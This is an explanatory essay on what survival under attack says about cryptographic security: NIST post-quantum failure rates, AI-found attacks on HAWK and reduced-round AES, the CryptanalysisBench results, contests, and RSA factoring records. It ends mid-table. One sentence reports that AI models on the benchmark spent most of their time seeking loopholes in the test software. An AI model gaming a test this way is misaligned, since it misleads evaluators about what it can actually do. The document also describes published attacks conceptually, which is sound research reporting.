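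The schemes that NIST advanced failed more often than the unbroken group as a whole. One would expect the opposite, because NIST could see which submissions were already broken and could also consider the quality of the analysis, expert comments and the designers' safety margins. Bernstein reports that the differences across the groups are statistically significant and don't follow the pattern one might expect.

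Because the groups overlap, the most useful comparison is between the schemes NIST advanced and those it dropped while they were still unbroken. Bernstein's percentages allow a rough estimate. About ten of the schemes NIST advanced failed. If nearly all of these failures came after the first round, then about two of the roughly 20 unbroken schemes that NIST dropped also failed later, or around one in ten. If NIST had chosen at random from the unbroken submissions, it would have picked so many of the later failures only a few percent of the time.

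Bernstein's figures can't show whether NIST chose badly, because after January 2019 cryptanalysts concentrated on the schemes that NIST had advanced. They had little reason to spend months on a scheme that was no longer a candidate, so some of the dropped schemes probably have flaws that nobody has looked for. Bernstein cautions that actual failure rates could be much higher than the known ones, and the undercount is probably worst for the dropped schemes.

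The failures are also not independent. In 2020 Magali Bardet and colleagues greatly improved the attacks on one family of error-correcting codes, which left two second-round candidates, ROLLO and RQC, far below their claimed security. ROLLO was a merger of three submissions, so this work could account for as many as four failures. A test that treats each submission as a separate trial makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

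Bernstein's definition of "broken" also covers attacks of very different severity. It includes schemes for which the best attack takes somewhat less work than a key search on AES-128, even though nobody could carry out that attack and larger parameters might repair the scheme. It also includes Rainbow, whose key a laptop can recover in a weekend. The definition does have the advantage of holding designers to the security they claimed. Without such a rule, people can decide after each attack that it wasn't serious enough to count.

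In 2019 NIST was selecting schemes for further study and did not present them as safe to use. None of the schemes it has since chosen for standardization has suffered a break like Rainbow's or SIKE's. Bernstein has a stake in the matter, since he helped design Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime and SPHINCS+, and NIST passed over NTRU Prime in favor of Kyber, but anyone can check his count against the published attacks. The count supports the limited conclusion that, among schemes unbroken in 2019, NIST's approval did not indicate a lower risk of a later break.

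### How often did survivors fail later?

Bernstein's figures give the risk at publication and at the end of the first round. Following the 15 schemes that NIST kept in July 2020 extends the series. Three of these, Rainbow, SIKE and GeMSS, later failed by his standard. GeMSS is a multivariate signature scheme that Chengdong Tao, Albrecht Petzoldt and Ding attacked in late 2020.

| Schemes considered | Years since publication | Number | Broken later | Share |
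|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions, December 2017 | 0 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| All unbroken submissions, January 2019 | 1.1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Third-round candidates, July 2020 | 2.6 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Third-round candidates still unbroken in early July 2022 | 4.5 | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Third-round candidates still unbroken in August 2022 | 4.6 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows cover failures up to Bernstein's 2023 paper, and the other three cover failures up to late 2026. Those three also include only schemes that NIST had kept, so selection may explain part of the fall in the failure rate. The final row excludes attacks that remove only a few bits of security. It also excludes the quantum attack on lattice problems that Anthropic published in November 2026, which is far slower than existing attacks at practical sizes, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical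 Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

Surviving the first year improved a scheme's chances. Cryptanalysts broke 30% of the submissions in the first 13 months, and about 6% of the remaining ones per year after that. That is still a high rate for schemes meant to protect data for decades. Someone who trusted every scheme that survived the first round would have seen a quarter of them broken within five years.

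The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the 12 schemes had a 22% chance of failing within those four years, and the failures were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The failures also aren't independent, because seven of the 12 schemes rely on lattices, so a single discovery could damage several at once. SIKE went from unbroken to broken within a month, after more than four years in the process. Its record up to June 2022 would not have distinguished it from the schemes that have lasted.

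Beullens's first attacks on Rainbow gave some warning, as they came 16 months before the decisive attack. For public-key schemes, the closest equivalent to attacking reduced-round versions is attacking smaller parameters, but this shows only how much more computation known methods need as the parameters grow. Castryck and Decru used a new method that broke SIKE at every parameter size.

### The age of the underlying problem

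Time in a competition may be a poor predictor of a scheme's survival because only a small part of the relevant study happens there. The process took less than seven years from publication to the first standards, and cryptanalysts had to split their attention among dozens of designs early on. The mathematical problem underlying a scheme may have been studied for much longer, including by people who had never heard of the scheme. For example, Classic McEliece closely follows a design for encryption based on error-correcting codes that Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. Attacks have improved over the decades, forcing users to choose larger keys, but nobody has found a fast way to break the scheme with his original type of code.

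The age of the exact problem an attacker must solve is what matters. Mathematicians had studied isogenies between elliptic curves for decades before 2011, but SIKE also published points that an attacker could use, and finding a path between curves with their help was a new problem. Finding the path without those points is still hard, and SQIsign relies on a problem of that kind. Similarly, solving random quadratic equations is an old and difficult problem, but Rainbow and SFLASH used equations with a hidden structure, which the attackers targeted. UOV, the simpler 1999 scheme from which Rainbow developed, has less of this structure and is still a candidate.

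Even so, an old problem can get easier. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein describes how confidence in lattices has eroded. A 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that an attack would take about 2^150 operations. Many later papers each removed a few bits from such estimates, so FrodoKEM, a supposedly conservative scheme derived from the 2010 proposal, now uses much larger dimensions. Further speedups appeared in October and December 2025, and a February 2026 paper claimed to save a few more bits by exploiting the structure of the lattices in ML-KEM.

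That structure makes keys smaller and is newer than lattice problems in general. Craig Gentry used an earlier and simpler form, the ideal lattice, in a 2009 system for computing on encrypted data. More than 14,000 papers have cited his work, and researchers have since developed a fast quantum attack on the system with its standard choice of lattice. Kyber's designers had responded to earlier progress against ideal lattices by choosing a less structured kind, but Bernstein doubts that the attacks will stay confined to ideal lattices. He recommends using post-quantum schemes together with elliptic-curve cryptography, so that an attacker has to break both.

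Age alone would not have given NIST a reason to prefer Kyber to Rainbow. Oded Regev introduced learning with errors, the lattice problem from which Kyber's derives, in 2005, the year Rainbow appeared, and Kyber's more structured version is several years younger. But mathematicians had been improving general methods for lattices since the early 1980s, while few people had studied Rainbow's particular structure closely. Beullens thought Rainbow needed a simpler description before other cryptanalysts could approach it, which suggests how few had studied it. Age probably predicts survival only because older problems have usually received more attention, and no one has a good measure of attention.

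NIST is similarly cautious in its plans for the additional signatures. In IR 8610, Alagic and colleagues describe the security assumptions of HAWK and SQIsign as relatively novel and call understanding them more fully a primary challenge. They also expect the multivariate candidates to take longer, and think NIST is unlikely to standardize any of them without another round of evaluation. On NIST's mailing list, John Mattsson inferred that only FAEST, MQOM and SDitH have a realistic chance of becoming standards without another round. FAEST's security depends largely on AES, which will have been under public attack for about thirty years by the end of the third round.

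## What did AI-run cryptanalysis do to confidence built on human attack?

Until recently, confidence in a cipher came from the failures of human attackers. On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had largely worked out by itself. One put an end to HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had been public for less than four years and that NIST had moved into its third round in May. The other sped up the best attack on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds. AES had been public for 28 years.

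### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is fast, its signatures are only 555 bytes, and it needs only whole-number arithmetic. NIST promoted it after 18 months of evaluation, according to *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (NIST, 2026). But the reviewers had reservations about its novel security assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) quotes their request for more analysis of the problem that the attack exploited two months later.

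A HAWK key describes a lattice, here an ordinary square grid in hundreds of dimensions. A set of arrows describes the grid if adding whole-number multiples of them can reach every grid point. The secret key is a set of short arrows, which the owner needs for signing. The public key gives the lengths of a set of long arrows for the same grid and the angles between them. It is easy to compute long arrows from short ones but very hard to recover short arrows from long ones.

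A square grid has many symmetries. Reflecting graph paper across a diagonal, for example, maps every grid point to a grid point. Someone who sees only the long arrows can't tell where the axes run, so nearly all of these symmetries are hidden. Finding one would help an attacker a great deal, because the points that a reflection leaves in place form a grid with fewer dimensions. The work needed to solve lattice problems grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the bits of security.

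People had worked out this much a year earlier. In 2024 Luo and colleagues used one symmetry to break an assumption behind HAWK's security proof, which the designers then amended. Van Gent and Pulles later proved in *HAWK* (2025) that an attacker who knew a further symmetry, beyond the few obvious ones, could cut the problem to at most half its size. They knew of no way to find one, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

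Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how Anthropic's attack finds one:

1. HAWK calculates with numbers written as lists of n coefficients, where n is 512 for HAWK-512. Reversing the sign of every second coefficient leaves the rules of addition and multiplication intact.
2. The attacker uses this fact to build a new grid from the public key. It has n dimensions, half as many as the key's own grid, and a shortest arrow in it reveals a hidden symmetry of the key's grid.
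3. An existing algorithm by Léo Ducas finds such an arrow by solving a series of problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for HAWK-512.
4. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the symmetry into a secret key that can sign messages.

NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page lists Ducas and Pulles among HAWK's ten designers, so members of the HAWK team had supplied two of the tools. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, notes that the team knew most of the ingredients well.

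| Version | Purpose | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | practice target for cryptanalysts | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | proposed for use | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | proposed for use | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The figures for the two larger versions count elementary logic gates. By these estimates, the attack removes between 28% and 41% of the bits of HAWK's key strength, though Anthropic describes it as effectively cutting that strength in half. For HAWK-512, this still reduces the work needed for a break by a factor of about four trillion.

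Only the attack on HAWK-256 is practical. It takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the recovered key produces signatures that the official software accepts. The attack on HAWK-512 would take 2^108 operations, which nobody can carry out, but that is too few for even NIST's lowest security category. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29. It said straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Anthropic had sent the team the attack in June, so the team had weeks to consider the decision.

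Anthropic reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

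Nobody recorded how many hours people had spent on HAWK before that, so nobody can say how much more productive the model was. People might also have found the attack fairly soon. Cong Ling and colleagues had presented a related method at a conference earlier in 2026, and the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports in a newsletter that another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to draft a weaker attack on HAWK by July 17. Ling wrote on NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". That is fair for HAWK, but one would also expect a scheme like HAWK to fail, because it relied on a new problem with a lot of structure, as SIKE had.

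### Seven-round AES

The AES result extends a long line of meet-in-the-middle attacks, including the one that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013. The attacker first computes a huge table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce, then guesses part of the key, uses it to strip off the outer rounds, and looks for the resulting pattern in the table. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values for each lookup. Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint of the pattern that is the same for all 256 values, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Anthropic estimates that, with some further savings, the whole attack runs 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

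The new method speeds up an attack that used to take about 2^99 operations by a factor of 2^8 to 2^10. The attacker must also get 2^105 chosen blocks encrypted under one key, which would take far longer than the computation being sped up. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists an older version that needs only 2^97 chosen blocks and 2^99 operations, so the older version still takes less work if the victim's encryptions are counted. Like its predecessors, the new attack reaches only seven rounds, so AES keeps its security margin of three rounds.

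The researcher had to push the model to try at all. In an early run, it reported that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". That is a reasonable inference from the human record, but it nearly stopped the search. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After the researcher turned down proposals for easier targets, the model found the new fingerprint within about three days and refined the attack over the next few.

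Checking the result took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to become confident that the method was correct. They couldn't run the full attack. The code Anthropic released recovers complete keys only for a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For real seven-round AES, it measures parts of the attack, and the researchers calculated the total from those. The factor of 200 to 800 is therefore an estimate, as is normal for attacks of this size, but few outside specialists have had time to examine it. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because anyone can generate a HAWK-256 key and see whether the program recovers it.

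Anthropic also reported preliminary results on other ciphers. The largest gain was on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of blocks and 2^86 operations. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 blocks and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds, though cryptanalysts had reached nine rounds by 2000 with an impractical attack. It sped up attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. The gains on AES and SHA-1, which people have studied intensively, are small compared with the gain on LEA. That fits the idea that a new attacker finds less where people have already looked hard, although a handful of ciphers picked by one company can't establish it.

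### CryptanalysisBench

A more systematic test came out a week before the HAWK attack. Fluri and colleagues, from several universities and Anthropic, assembled 191 ciphers, hash functions and public-key schemes, mostly from four NIST competitions. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of them. For nearly all of the other 142, the group found none in the literature, so it also made weakened versions at three levels of difficulty, for instance by cutting rounds or shortening keys.

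A model gets a scheme's source code and documentation and must write a program that breaks the scheme. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests the rules allow. An attack counts as a break only if the model's program succeeds again with fresh keys. Where a blind guess would be right half the time, the model's program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries. Each model had two attempts at each task, under a time limit.

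| Share of schemes broken | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes with known attacks | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
| Weakened, easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| Weakened, medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% |
| Weakened, hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| No known practical attack, full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% |

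The first row is weak evidence about whether models can find new attacks, because a model may remember the published one. The results on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, give some idea of what models can do without remembering an attack, because the attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Several models still recovered the secret under some of the test conditions, and none of them used the published attack's main method.

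The last row overstates how many designs the models broke. Together they broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of these breaks were possible because of programming errors in the submitted code, and two because the specification left out something important. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself.

SpoC is a cipher that encrypts and authenticates messages on small devices. Its 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step when the message is empty, so an attacker can learn the cipher's full internal state with two requests and run the scrambling backward to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found this attack. Earlier public attacks had worked only on weakened or smaller versions.

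KINDI is a lattice scheme from the post-quantum process. Its designers saved time by leaving out a standard check during decryption, relying on an incorrect proof that the scheme was secure without it. Mythos 5 recovered the secret key by submitting slightly altered messages to the scheme and observing its responses. NIST had dropped KINDI in January 2019, so this is an example of the undiscovered flaws that Bernstein's failure rates can't include.

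The models found only two design flaws in 142 schemes, but their failure to find more is weak evidence that the remaining schemes are secure. No model broke SIKE, although the attack by Castryck and Decru had been public for four years. The models often identified the right method and then ran out of time while programming it. On the full-strength tasks, most of them spent the rest of their time looking for loopholes in the test software. Fluri and colleagues also couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

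### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography based on results from an internal research version of Claude. One describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of structured lattice problem behind NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers on November 16. By publication, they had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. CIRG lists 21 members, among them Dan Boneh of Stanford, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both of the affected standards.

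CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains the attack. The lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA consist of k structured pieces of size n. If k stays fixed and n grows, the attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. The standards, however, keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which also increases the attack's running time. Even for the smallest versions, the group estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations under assumptions that favor the attacker, whereas trying every key of the strongest version of AES takes 2^256 attempts.

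The best known attacks on the two standards are therefore the same as before, but the case for structured lattices in general has changed. Cryptographers had hoped that the extra structure would not help an attacker much. Bernstein had doubted this, and the new result supports him, at least in theory. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

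The group recommends that organizations keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It advises them to choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and make individual schemes easy to replace. It also wants NIST to standardize a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

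People have checked only part of this. Three researchers who had reviewed the attack paper spoke to NPR before its release, and one called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (NPR, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). But no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs at publication, according to Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Anthropic also released the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check, step by step, that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and Anthropic says only AI models have done so. The review group also used AI models to estimate the cost, and calls its assessment initial.

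Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. It regards this, together with the supporting papers, as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers. AI had already strengthened the theory of lattices in August, when OpenAI published a proof that even finding a roughly nearest lattice point is as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert says there had been little progress on this question in more than 20 years. He finds the proof reassuring but not a guarantee, because ciphers rely on easier versions of the problem.

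### Claims that collapsed

Several other announcements in 2026 would have been more serious than any of these attacks if they had been right. On June 25, Ling and three colleagues published "Cryptanalysis of HAWK: a Guessing Game", which proposed a method for recovering HAWK keys in polynomial time. If it had worked, no practical increase in key size could have saved the scheme. The argument depended on four unproven assumptions, which Ling and colleagues considered very plausible but said they had not yet tested.

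Saarinen tried to program the attack with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The attack makes random attempts until one succeeds, so its speed depends on how often they succeed. In a toy version with n = 8, a crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries. With n = 16, it failed in all 51 tries, and a related quantity that should have grown slowly had become about 360 times larger. The fourth assumption was wrong. Saarinen (2026) adds a machine-checked argument that, under stated assumptions, the running time is more than polynomial. Ling and his colleagues had already conceded the error on June 30. HAWK survived this claimed break in June, but its designers withdrew it because of a real one at the end of July.

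In early August, Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm would break more or less all lattice cryptography. Reviewers soon found errors in the proof, but the proof might have been repairable, and nobody has a quantum computer to test the algorithm on. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that by August 15, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself cannot work.

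A 2026 paper gives a much faster way to tell a public key in McEliece's code-based encryption from random data, but this alone doesn't let anyone read messages. The paper also sketches a way to decrypt them, but its authors couldn't run that part from start to finish. Saarinen calls it a conjecture and has seen no convincing evidence either way.

If models make claims like these easier to produce, experts will have more of them to check. According to Qtonic Quantum, people on NIST's mailing list responded to the HAWK attack by asking that AI-generated results come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. A machine-checkable proof would not have been enough for the lattice papers, where the formal statements also need checking, and a working demonstration is impossible for a quantum algorithm.

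### Counting the failures

HAWK's two rounds of review were evidence of what human cryptanalysts could find in the time they spent on it, but much weaker evidence of what could be found by an attacker who can read the whole literature and pursue many ideas at once. Such an attacker doesn't need to be more original than people. Peikert says that most AI results in the field before August combined known pieces, like dominoes that people had already lined up without seeing how to topple the first.

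He has a similar explanation for the late progress against McEliece, which apparently did not involve AI. Cryptanalysts had spent years refining variations on one method, and the new attack came from researchers in a neighboring field who used different mathematics. A long record of attempted attacks can therefore reflect a lot of effort but only a few ideas.

AES is the best evidence that a record of withstanding human attack can carry over to AI attack. Anthropic spent about as much on it as on HAWK, with the same model, and modestly improved an attack that was already impractical. Besides its age, AES had the advantage of being a block cipher, which can be as messy as its designers like. A public-key scheme needs enough mathematical structure for the owner's key to work, and an attacker may be able to use the same structure. One project of about a week also adds little to 28 years of study.

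Outsiders would learn more from such projects if they knew about the ones that failed. The review group, Peikert included, urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they devoted to each. The published record consists mainly of successes. Anthropic gave the cost of its attacks on HAWK and AES, but in July it published no list of the schemes on which its model had made no progress. Breaking one scheme out of five would be alarming for the rest of the field, whereas breaking one out of two hundred would give some support to the other 199. Outsiders also can't properly weigh the model's failure to improve attacks on unstructured lattices without knowing how much effort went into the attempt.

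Companies can count the tokens, hours and dollars a model uses far more easily than anyone can reconstruct the hours that people spent on HAWK. But a count of model time can mislead, so a useful report would also have to describe what the model did. A report that only counted model time would have listed Anthropic's first runs on AES as failed attacks, although the model spent them arguing that there was nothing to find.

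## What do prizes and challenge problems measure?

Companies that sell encryption sometimes offer a prize to anyone who can break it, and cite the unclaimed prize as evidence that the product is secure. Prizes are also appealing because they are measured in money, the most useful unit for an attacker's costs. If nobody claims a $1 million prize, does that show that a break costs at least $1 million?

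### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (December 1998) that an unclaimed prize shows almost nothing. One reason is that the rules are usually unfair to the attacker. Sponsors tend to keep the algorithm secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, and accept only one kind of success, whereas cryptanalysts normally count any weakness as a result. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the original text. Nobody won, but cryptanalysts later broke FEAL several times by different methods.

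Nobody controls the analysis in a contest, so the entrants may not be competent, or they may duplicate each other's work. If ten people each spend 100 hours, the target may have received 1,000 hours of distinct analysis or the same 100 hours ten times.

Schneier's third objection is that the prizes are too small. A $10,000 prize paid for 80 hours, or two weeks, of a competent cryptanalyst's time at $125 an hour, a rate he considered conservative. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so at $250 an hour the same prize pays for one week. A $100,000 prize pays for ten weeks, and $1 million for about two years. At that rate, the 1,000 hours that the Twofish team spent attacking its own cipher would cost $250,000, and IBM's 17 person-years on DES would cost about $8.5 million.

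The sponsor also pays only the winner. For someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10,000, the attempt is worth at most $1,000 of their time, or four hours at $250 an hour. Language models have improved the odds for some targets, since $100,000 of model use was enough to find the attack on HAWK.

*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, points out that a successful attacker may keep quiet during the contest, wait until the product ships, and then exploit the flaw for much more than the prize. Outsiders can't distinguish this silence from failure. In November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the rumors partly to a blog comment by the computer scientist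 Scott Aaronson, who had said he didn't know how much to believe them. The paper Anthropic released that month had nothing to do with RSA. Nobody could have refuted the rumors by pointing out that the largest RSA challenge number was still unfactored, because a company with such a method could have kept it secret.

Schneier's company ran a fairer contest, offering $10,000 for the best critical analysis of Twofish by anyone outside its design team. The design was public, and partial results could win. Such contests can produce useful research, but Schneier still denied that surviving one measures security.

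### Schechter's market price for a flaw

In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a kind of reward that avoids several of these problems. In *How to Buy Better Testing* and a companion paper, he suggested that software companies buy reports of flaws in an open market:

1. The company promises a small reward to the first person who reports a previously unknown flaw.
2. As long as nobody claims the reward, it keeps rising.
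3. When someone reports a flaw, the company pays the current amount, repairs the flaw and starts again from a lower reward.

A tester who can find a flaw with $5,000 of work would like to wait until the reward reaches $50,000, but a rival may report the same flaw first. Competition therefore pushes testers to claim the reward soon after it covers their costs. The reward claimed is an upper limit on what that flaw cost to find, provided the tester did not work at a loss. The highest reward that has gone unclaimed is a lower limit on the cost of finding the next flaw. A company whose reward has reached $200,000 unclaimed could then show customers that its product is harder to break than a competing product whose flaws sell for $5,000.

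This offer is the best reply to Schneier, because it has no deadline, any flaw counts, and the reward rises until the work is worth someone's time. But it works only if enough skilled people know about the offer and trust the company to pay.

Treating an unclaimed reward as evidence of difficulty also assumes that testers can judge their chances. If a search costs C and succeeds with probability p, a tester will start only when the reward R satisfies pR > C. A search that costs $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of success needs a reward above $200,000. An unclaimed reward therefore shows that testers believe C/p is higher than R, and they can be wrong. In 2021 Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version of SIKE. Nobody claimed it for about a year, until Castryck and Decru's attack recovered the key in around six minutes.

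The price is also misleading if someone else pays more. An intelligence agency or criminal group may pay ten times the reward for a flaw, and testers who sell to them leave the reward unclaimed. Rewards for jailbreaks have the same problem.

Even a well-run market measures only the cost of finding a flaw for the first time. Using the flaw afterwards may cost almost nothing, whereas a key search on AES must be repeated in full for every new key. The measured price also cannot exceed what the sponsor can pay. Cryptographers estimate the cost of attacks that no prize could cover by measuring attacks on smaller problems and extrapolating.

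### What the RSA numbers measure

Schneier considered the RSA factoring challenge one of the few fair contests. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of such products of increasing size, offered money for their factors and kept no copy of the primes. Anyone can check an answer with a single multiplication. The challenge ended in 2007, before a team factored RSA-768, so the team could not collect the $50,000 prize for that number, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. People have continued to factor numbers from the list since the challenge ended.

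| Number | Size in bits | Factored | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | under 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 3, 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 19, 2026 | not published |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, so the amount of computation it represents depends on the processor. Some of the names give the number of decimal digits and others give the number of bits.

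All five factorizations used the number field sieve, the fastest known way to factor large numbers with ordinary computers. To factor a number N, it looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 91, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9, and 10 − 3 = 7 is a factor of 91. For large N, the sieve collects billions of partial equations, then uses a matrix calculation to combine some of them into such a pair.

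The factoring of RSA-260 has the best documented cost. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition ran the main computation on graphics processors (GPUs) and used AI coding agents to help write and tune the software. He collected 8.3 billion distinct equations and solved a matrix with about 656 million rows. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he estimated the cost at about $414,000 and made the sieving roughly ten times cheaper than before without any new mathematics.

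Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, one of the two researchers who published the HAWK attack, factored RSA-896 with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes but not the amount of computing used. The news site Freedom Bunker reports that he used up to 2,048 GPUs.

The sieve's running time grows roughly in proportion to exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)), so RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. Factoring it would cost around $1.1 million at Lu's efficiency, while the prize had been $75,000. A key of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same estimate. *New RSA number factored* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, uses a different formula and puts such a key at about ten billion times the work of RSA-260. At Lu's efficiency, the two estimates correspond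 to costs of about $40 quadrillion and $4 quadrillion, and even the lower one is dozens of times the world's annual economic output.

Extrapolating this far is risky because the formulas leave out things that matter in practice, including memory. But they have been reasonably accurate over shorter extrapolations. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 would take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, and the formula gives 2.6.

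The dates of the records are much less informative than their costs. ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* projected from the factoring of RSA-768 that 1,024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade. More than sixteen years later, the public record is 896 bits. The record did not change for ten years after 2009 or for six years after 2020, then rose twice in one month, so its timing depends heavily on when somebody decides to spend the money.

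Repeating old factorizations shows how fast the cost falls. Factoring the 512-bit RSA-155 set a record in 1999. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes software that factored it again in about 700 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $2,500 at Lu's prices. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are necessary for updating key size recommendations.

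The factoring challenge is much better at measuring how much computation known methods need than at testing for unknown ones. Eric Michael Cordian, replying to Schneier on the cypherpunks list in 1998, said that factoring prizes paid a few thousand dollars for factoring a slightly larger number than last time, while nobody offered $10 million for a new algorithm. Yet new algorithms have made a large difference. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers with better algorithms and faster machines factored a 129-digit number in eight months.

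An attacker may also be able to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. In 2026 Heninger and colleagues described a method that requires temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, with none of the usual formatting. After many queries and one large computation, the attacker can forge signatures without the service. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1,380 core-years of computation, whereas factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years.

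Most uses of RSA give no such access, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed yet. But *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that where the attack applies, it lowers the strength of a 2,048-bit key from 112 bits to 90. No one could have predicted this drop from even a perfect record of how much computing power factoring takes.

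### When the label prices the wrong attack

The RSA numbers work as a graded series because each size is harder than the last for the best known attack, and because they resemble real keys. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi ran a challenge on McEliece's code-based encryption in 2023 and 2024 that had neither property. TII gave each problem a label in bits and offered $10,000 for solving any problem labeled 70 or above. By the deadline in May 2024, the highest-labeled problem solved was TII-83.

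In 2026 Saarinen solved five more:

| Problem | Time to find the key | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| TII-129 | 4 hours 30 minutes | server with 28 virtual processors |
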